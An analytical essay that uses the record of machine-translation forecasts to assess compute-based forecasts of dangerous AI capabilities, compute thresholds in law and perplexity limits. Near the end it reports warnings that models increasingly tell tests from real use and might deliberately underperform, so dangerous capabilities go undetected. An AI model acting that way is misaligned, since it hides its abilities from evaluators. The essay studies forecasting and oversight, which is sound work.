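Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Models pick up much of it by learning to predict text. In 1962 he considered machines that learn, but called speculation about them premature at best. That was fair at the time, because a leading computer would have needed decades to train even IBM's Candide. His claim held for about half a century as a forecast for the foreseeable future, but was wrong as a claim about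 "never".

Although Bar-Hillel was too pessimistic about fully automatic translation, he was too optimistic about how soon people and machines together could produce high-quality translations commercially. In a heading in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he described this more modest goal as attainable in the near future. But in 1966, ALPAC found that edited machine output cost more than twice as much as work by freelance translators.

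### Forecasts from hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. To estimate the brain's computing power, he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed in the 2020s, based on the falling price of computers.

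The forecast date depends surprisingly little on the details. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version of Moravec's estimate that used a tenth as much computation as the later one and a budget of $10,000, and gave a date of 2020 or 2030. The later version required 100 times as much computation per dollar. That is fewer than seven doublings, or seven to ten years at 1990s rates, and computers were by then improving faster than before.

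Moravec gave no separate date for translation, but listed it among the disappointments of early AI and blamed weak computers. In his account, AI programs had about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. If so, translation programs ran on hardware that improved much less than the general trend implies, and the rule-based era is a weaker test of whether better hardware improves translation. However, faster hardware alone would not have changed the translations produced by a fixed set of rules.

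The best translation systems came close to professional translators in the decade Moravec had named. The timing supports his forecast more than his reasoning, which left out the training text and new designs that the systems needed. Moravec expected robots to learn on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as fast as their own processors. Such a supercomputer, running at 10¹⁷ operations a second, would need about a year to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 160 years to train Grok 4.

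The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also bases forecasts on exponential growth in technology, predicted in a 1999 book that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translate speech between many pairs of languages. In the Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, his 2010 assessment of his own forecasts, he rated this one "essentially correct", citing evidence that included Jibbigo, a phone app that covered five languages. A year later, in HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, he said of spoken translation, "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet", so by his own later description the forecast was too early.

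IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring these predictions "difficult and contentious". Kurzweil rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, but words in them such as "common" can be interpreted in many ways.

In the HuffPost interview, Kurzweil also predicted that machines would translate as well as people by 2029. That date now looks about right, or even slightly late, for written text in major languages, but it is still in doubt for speech and for most of the world's languages. He expected the improvement to come from larger databases for the statistical approach of Google's Franz Och. The date may still prove right, although that approach was already close to its plateau and the method has since changed.

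### Surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months before Google published its neural system. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers for a task, each pairing a year with the probability that AI could do the task by then. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50% as the forecast.

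| Survey | Task | Respondents | Median wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Translate about as well as a fluent bilingual with no training in translation | 42 | 8 years | 2024 |
| 2016 | Translate speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films | 38 | 10 years | 2026 |
| 2016 | Translate a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document | 35 | 16.6 years | 2033 |
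| 2019 | "Human-level translation" | 9 | 10 years | 2029 |

The first task covered most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Nobody seems to have run exactly this test. But in WMT's 2024 evaluation, which used professional translators as the standard, human translations were not in the top group for four of eleven language pairs. Machines had therefore probably passed the lower standard of an untrained bilingual by 2024, and perhaps a year or two earlier. The forecast for this task is the most accurate dated forecast in the record.

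The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed a panel again. The predicted date was five years later than in the earlier survey, even though the Transformer had appeared in the meantime. The change may mean nothing, because only nine people answered and their answers ranged from 1 year to 200.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked what had caused the past decade's progress. The median respondent thought that AI would have progressed 60% less if hardware prices had fallen only half as far on a logarithmic scale, 50% less with half as much algorithmic progress, and 50% less with half as much work on training data. These reductions add up to 160%, so the researchers' answers, like the translation experiments, do not divide progress into a separate share for each factor.

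Such forecasts can change quickly. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, and the expected dates were on average one year earlier than in 2022. The expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The accurate translation forecast was for only eight years ahead, and it was made when neural systems were already overtaking phrase-based ones.

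### The time editors need

Another forecast extrapolates the time people spend editing machine translations. In 2022, the Italian company Translated reported that its professional editors needed about 2 seconds per word to check and correct machine output, down from about 3.5 seconds in 2015. It estimated that checking a good human translation takes about 1 second per word, and expected machine output to reach that level within the decade.

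Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, which fits both a linear and an exponential decline. If it keeps falling by 0.21 seconds a year, it will reach 1 second by 2027. The excess over 1 second fell by 60%, from 2.5 seconds to 1, and if it keeps shrinking by 60% every seven years, 0.4 seconds of it will remain in 2029.

Editing time is a good test of Bar-Hillel's claim that machine output would always need an editor. But Translated sells translation, and it chose the texts, languages and editors. Editors can also become faster because they have better software, get used to machine errors, or let more errors through.

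### A simple backtest

Suppose a forecaster knows only how fast compute is growing and how much each doubling currently improves translation. At the pre-2010 rate of one doubling every 20 months, compute doubles 120/20 = 6 times in ten years.

| Year of forecast | Gain per doubling | Forecast for ten years later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | None that anyone had measured | Rough output that needs editing | Correct |
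| 1990 | None for rule-based programs | Much the same, with larger dictionaries | Roughly correct for products, but research had moved to statistics |
| 2005 | 0.15 to 0.5 BLEU | 0.9 to 3 points higher | Too low, since one system gained 8.9 points between 2008 and 2012 |
| 2013 | 0.15 to 0.5 BLEU | 0.9 to 3 points higher | Too low within three years |

The last two rows use Google's n-gram rates for web and news text, and assume that text grows as fast as compute. For 2013, we can start from the 37.0 that the best phrase-based system scored on the 2014 English–French test:

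- with news text, 37.0 + 6 × 0.5 = 40.0 in 2023;
- with web text, 37.0 + 6 × 0.15 = 37.9 in 2023.

Google's combined neural system scored 41.2 on that test in 2016. Those 4.2 extra points would have taken 8.4 doublings, or 14 years, at the news rate of 0.5 points per doubling, and 28 doublings, or about 47 years, at the web rate. Google's human raters also scored the neural system higher, so the gain was not just an artefact of BLEU.

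A better-informed forecaster might have noticed that compute was now doubling every six months. That rate gives 20 doublings by 2023 and a forecast of 40.0 to 47.0, which no longer looks too low. But the forecaster could have reached this higher figure only by ignoring a limit on the method, since 20 doublings also require a million times as much text, which did not exist.

Some forecasts, such as Dostert's in 1954, predicted progress too early because no method could turn faster machines into better translations. Others, as in 2013, predicted it too late because a new method changed what the machines could do. The 2005 forecast was too low because it left out small improvements in method and additional parallel text.

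### Allowing for new methods

One reply is that a sensible forecaster would not assume a fixed method, but would expect new methods to appear at their historical rate. By 2013, machine translation had completely changed its method once in 59 years, from rules to statistics. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/59), or 16%. Counting the move from translating words to translating phrases as a second change raises the chance to 29%.

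This forecaster would have done better, because their range of outcomes would have included what happened. But they would still have considered no change the most likely outcome. The history also gave little idea of how much a new method would add, since statistical translation took about five years of work to become competitive with commercial programs.

Extrapolating the total improvement, whatever its source, produces the opposite error. The Canadian system gained 8.9 points in four years, which implies a gain of 22 points in ten years, or a score of 59 on the English–French test. The Transformer reached about 41 or 42 in 2017. The two tests are not comparable point for point, but so large a gap suggests the forecast would have been far too high.

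### Which forecasts people remember

The 1954 predictions are famous because they failed, and a collection of famous forecasts makes forecasters look less accurate than they were. In the same year, Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had found the difficulties of mechanical translation enormous. A newspaper editorial six days after the demonstration pointed out that 250 words were far from a whole language. Hutchins notes that researchers later became less willing to speculate for journalists, so the record probably contains too few forecasts from the cautious decades. The surveys largely avoid this selection bias because researchers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

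The choice of dates also affects the backtest. A forecast of little change over the next ten years would have been roughly right in almost any year between the late 1950s and the 1980s. Two of the four dates here fall shortly before large gains, which makes simple extrapolation look less reliable than it was for most of the record.

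## What the translation record implies for forecasting dangerous capabilities from compute

A forecaster using only compute growth would have predicted progress in translation badly whenever the method was about to change. Many forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping with weapons or large cyberattacks, also start from compute. Most now add a term for better algorithms, but the translation record suggests that the effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from that of compute.

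### From compute to a date

A simple compute-based forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute the capability would need with today's methods. Suppose it is 10²⁸ FLOP.
2. Compare that with the largest known training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is 20 times as large.
3. Project the growth of effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, through cheaper chips and bigger budgets, and better algorithms add a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.
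4. Calculate when it reaches the requirement, which takes ln 20 / ln 15 = 1.1 years.

The estimate in step 1 is usually the least certain. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the true requirement is 100 times higher than estimated, the capability arrives ln 100 / ln 15 = 1.7 years later than forecast. If budgets stay flat and chips improve by 49% a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same error delays the date by 3.1 years.

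The best-known forecast of this kind is the 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the brain as a guide to the compute required. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood. The total for all animal brains in evolutionary history is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put most weight on estimates between these extremes, for neural networks of roughly the brain's size, and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

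PaLM passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 2022 without transforming the world. This doesn't refute the report, because Cotra had expected that figure to be too low and gave it little weight. However, the anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on judgment.

Newer forecasts mostly extrapolate measured performance instead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on past data. Some predict scores from training compute and others from a model's release date. Release date also reflects improvements in methods and data, but a forecast based on it can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

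### Splitting the time-horizon trend

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* addresses that question using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

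The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon a function of effective compute, or training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The second makes algorithmic progress depend on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Together they give

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency),

with all growth rates in natural logarithms. The factor 0.454 comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models, in which the developers used one method at several sizes. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.50. Algorithmic efficiency has grown 3.5-fold, a rate of 1.27. The horizon therefore grows at 0.454 × 2.77 = 1.26 a year and doubles every 6.6 months.

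That match with METR's trend does not test the model, because the researchers calculated the algorithmic rate as the growth that compute did not explain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) converts the two rates into shares and attributes 46% of horizon growth (1.27 / 2.77) to software, with a range of 31% to 71%. Two other ways of dividing the growth give software shares of 40% and 52%.

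As in translation, the shares do not show what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on experiments that use compute, so a slowdown in compute growth reduces both the hardware and algorithmic terms. If algorithms improved independently of compute, the slowdown would reduce only the hardware term. The table uses the rates above to compare these assumptions.

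| Growth of compute | Horizon's doubling time if algorithms need more experimental compute | Doubling time if algorithms improve independently |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 2.1-fold a year, half the logarithmic rate | 13 months | 9 months |
| None | Exponential growth ends | 14 months |

The researchers applied their version to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that completes them 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest, the delay for even week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

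These dates already look rather late, since METR's newer measurements put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or just over four months. The measurements also become less reliable as the tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's 228 hand-designed tasks and criticizes how METR estimates the trend. Tadepalli points out that METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and that the other lengths are researchers' guesses.

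### How the translation cases bear on such forecasts

A forecast from compute alone would have produced false alarms for most of the years between 1954 and 1990, because rule-based programs could not use computation to acquire knowledge of language. Developers now have a method that learns almost anything they can present as text or scored practice. The risk of a false alarm is therefore smaller for writing malicious software than for tasks such as growing a virus in a laboratory, where much of the skill is never written down.

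The opposite error has already occurred with general models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. Someone extrapolating the earlier trend would have underestimated progress, much like a forecaster in 2013 who expected translation to keep using n-gram models. The new method also let developers use compute in a different way, both in training and while the model answers. A forecaster tracking only ordinary training compute would have missed this.

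PaLM also learned to translate as a by-product, partly from translated pairs that nobody had deliberately put into its training text. A developer's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what a large model can do. This is a reason to test every large model for dangerous capabilities, including models built for harmless purposes. It is also a reason to use compute as a trigger for those tests, since a regulator can ask about compute before anyone knows which abilities will emerge.

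Scarce data can hold a capability back even in a very large model. Translation of some low-resource languages improved more from added text than from a much larger model. If the same holds for knowledge about weapons, removing the few relevant documents from the training text might delay a dangerous ability more than a limit on compute would. But models learned to translate some languages with almost no parallel text because they had been trained on related ones. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology could similarly fill some of the gaps left by the removed documents.

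Small models tend to catch up with what larger models could do earlier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares leading developers with developers on low budgets. For both, chips deliver 1.36 times as much compute per dollar each year, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. On a flat budget, effective compute therefore grows 1.36 × 2.8 = 3.8-fold a year. If the leader's physical compute grows fivefold a year, its effective compute grows 14-fold, and the smaller developer takes about twice as long to reach each level, such as four years instead of two.

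This calculation assumes that the smaller developer works alone. Tencent's and Google's small translation models show how much faster developers can progress when they can train on an existing large model's output. The first large model with a dangerous ability may therefore shorten the wait for small models with the same ability.

### When a capability at 10²⁶ FLOP costs 10²⁵

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithmic progress divides the required compute by r each year, the requirement falls tenfold after ln 10 / ln r years. That is 2.1 years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60, so the table also includes the upper end.

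| Training compute | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what one fast gaming GPU could do in a year | 9.5 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

The dollar cost falls faster than the compute requirement because chips also improve. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the cost drops tenfold in 1.5 years at r = 3 and in about 10 months at r = 10.

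The last row should not be taken literally, since a single gaming GPU has too little memory for a large model. It also assumes that r stays the same down to that scale, and the work on scale-dependent improvements gives reason to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold compute saving in language models up to 2023, relative to an LSTM. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both scale-dependent, account for all but a factor of about 2.6. If future progress is similar, developers with small machines will gain much less from it than the headline rates suggest.

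However, that reconstruction leaves out better training data and training on a larger model's output. Both have mattered a great deal for small translation models, so small developers can probably achieve more than the remaining factor of 2.6 implies.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Their main requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

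*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that governments trying to regulate frontier AI largely assume that larger initial training runs bring more advanced abilities, while companies have turned to other methods such as reasoning. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. SB 53 partly allows for this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10²⁶-operation threshold, but it does not count the compute a model uses while answering.

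In the worked example, the compute needed for the capability stays above the EU threshold for one to two years at the two slower rates, but falls below the American threshold with the first gain in efficiency. Even so, a threshold can still serve its purpose if new capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Regulators would learn of the capabilities at that point, and software companies or health authorities would have a year or more to prepare before models trained with less compute had them too.

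A recent disclosure weakens this defence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Many took far less, and the models below 10²⁶ included some that advanced the frontier of capability. Some may still cross the American threshold, because SB 53 also counts later training. But a law that relies only on a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some of the most capable models when they are first released, well before any cheaper imitation appears. The revenue test would not help, because it applies only to companies that have trained a model above the threshold.

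The EU's lower figure is safer in this respect, but it covers more models that pose no unusual danger, and their number rises as compute gets cheaper. European law also provides more ways to correct mistakes. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, a developer can argue that a model above it does not, and the Commission can change the figure as algorithms improve. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

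Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers a much stricter use of thresholds. In this scenario, an international agreement prohibits training above a certain amount of compute, moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine the limit. Barnett describes four ways in which the limit could lose its effect:

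- developers learn to spread one large training run across many small, unmonitored clusters;
- algorithmic progress brings dangerous models below the limit;
- a new method, or more compute while a model runs, makes training compute less important;
- governments fail to enforce the restrictions on research.

Missing a model would do more damage under such an agreement than under the existing laws. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and the weights of leading open models fit into about a terabyte. Once such a model exists, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early, starting with tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them.

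Translation history partly supports the concern that better algorithms will erode limits on compute, because good methods such as the Transformer spread quickly once published. It offers less support for the fastest rates of erosion, because large gains often required larger machines. University researchers needed six years, as well as better software and hardware, to catch up with Google's n-gram models. If new algorithms depend on large experiments, a monitored limit on compute could also slow the research that would erode it.

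### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

One way to avoid the problem of efficiency is to limit what training achieves rather than how much compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. They would agree on limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

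Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39. A perplexity limit applies equally to two models with the same perplexity, even if one used a tenth of the compute to reach it, so the limit automatically accounts for better algorithms and data.

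OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on unseen text from its own software code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year since. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

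Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a basis for limits, mainly that it reflects only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on the reply, and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

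| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Translation researchers had already found that loss sometimes kept improving while translations got worse. Both cases are reasons not to treat loss as a measure of any particular ability.

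Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, which would cost almost nothing. And if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think that developers could game perplexity. They give the example of an extremely capable model built never to use the letter "Z". It would assign low probability to ordinary text, so its perplexity would be misleadingly high. They still think a perplexity limit is good, though less good than other proposals, and note that Pachocki had already acknowledged four problems: laboratories' figures are hard to compare,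 loss is remote from practical tests of danger, it misses progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Kaplan's objection about gaming seems strong. Tencent and Google trained translation models on automatic metrics, and the scores then overstated the quality of the translations. A perplexity limit would reward companies for making a model look worse, which is easier than making it look better. An auditor could reduce the problem by briefly training the model on text similar to the test text before measuring it, so that a missing letter or an odd format mattered less. But this would require access to the model and would not address reinforcement learning.

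Both companies also have commercial interests in how any limit works, because a single measure would restrict some developers sooner than others. But their positions are closer than they appear. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A combination would be harder to game than either perplexity or compute alone, because a model with a suspiciously high perplexity would still have to do badly on the other tests to stay under the limit.

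### Efficiency and a software-driven intelligence explosion

The rate of algorithmic progress matters even more if AI systems can improve AI without more chips. Tadepalli models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

The model treats AI research as many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is held up until people finish the tasks AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

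For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return on research. Growth can sustain itself only if both returns exceed 1, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than a doubling on each side. (For capability, what has to double is the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research.)

The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After subtracting the part of horizon growth that came from more compute, the return is 3.45.

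The return on capability is thus well above 1, while the return on efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. This figure depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation is more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

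The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Dividing each estimate by 0.86 gives the return it would imply on its own.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training compute of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
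| Language-model improvements that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues. If it is the right measure for a world with a fixed number of chips, an explosion cannot happen in this model. If one of the first three is right, efficiency meets the threshold for one. The dispute over whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute therefore matters for forecasting an explosion as well as for the history of translation.

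Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes experiments the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion by assumption. Yet Tadepalli takes the 46% software share from that work and treats it as progress that could occur without more compute. If experiments were the bottleneck, some of that progress would disappear once compute stopped growing. The translation record suggests that algorithmic progress depends at least partly on experiments, because researchers developed attention and the Transformer by training many networks on GPUs. The record cannot show how well AI researchers would manage with fewer experiments.

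### How far the analogy holds

Translation was unusually well suited to machine learning. People had already produced millions of examples for other purposes, and a partly correct translation was still useful. Progress was therefore gradual, and researchers could measure it long before machines approached the quality of professional translators.

Some dangerous capabilities may need high reliability to be useful at all. If an attack has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 95% of the time will complete the whole attack 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. A small, steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the attack. A forecaster who recorded only completed attacks would have very little warning of this jump, and would get more by measuring the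 individual steps.

The time horizon raises the same issue. Tadepalli cites a simple model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, a system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time can achieve 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. Attackers who can try repeatedly with little to lose may accept a 50% success rate, while someone handling a dangerous pathogen may not. The same capability forecast can therefore imply very different dates for different threats.

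Data and feedback also differ between threats. Much of the practical knowledge behind biological weapons is rare or secret, and laboratory experiments are slow, so low-resource languages are a better comparison for biological weapons than German is. Computer attacks have much more of both. The internet holds enormous amounts of code, and a program can check automatically whether an attack has worked, so a model can practise without human examples. Translation never had such a reliable check. Cyber capabilities could therefore improve faster than the translation record suggests.

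Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. They also report that criminals and state-linged groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Translation evaluators had unreliable metrics and inconsistent judges, but they did not have to worry that a system might deliberately underperform.

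The largest difference may be that AI now helps to find algorithms. People invented every major translation method, and decades passed between some ideas and their first successful test. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, the intervals between new methods in the translation record will be too long to guide forecasts.

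The translation record is still worth using because it covers more than seventy years and several kinds of hardware, and it includes both the forecasts people made and what then happened. In image recognition and language modelling too, the measured contribution of algorithms depends on the starting point and the scale, so this dependence is unlikely to be peculiar to translation. The record is useful for finding hidden assumptions in a forecast, such as that the method will stay fixed, that data is unlimited or that savings are the same at every scale.

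The translation record is much less useful for supplying numbers. Machine translation changed methods completely three times between 1954 and 2026. If such changes arrive at random, the 95% interval for the chance of another within a decade runs from 8% to 70%. Even that range depends on the assumptions that dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern as translation and that AI systems will not find the next method sooner than people would have.
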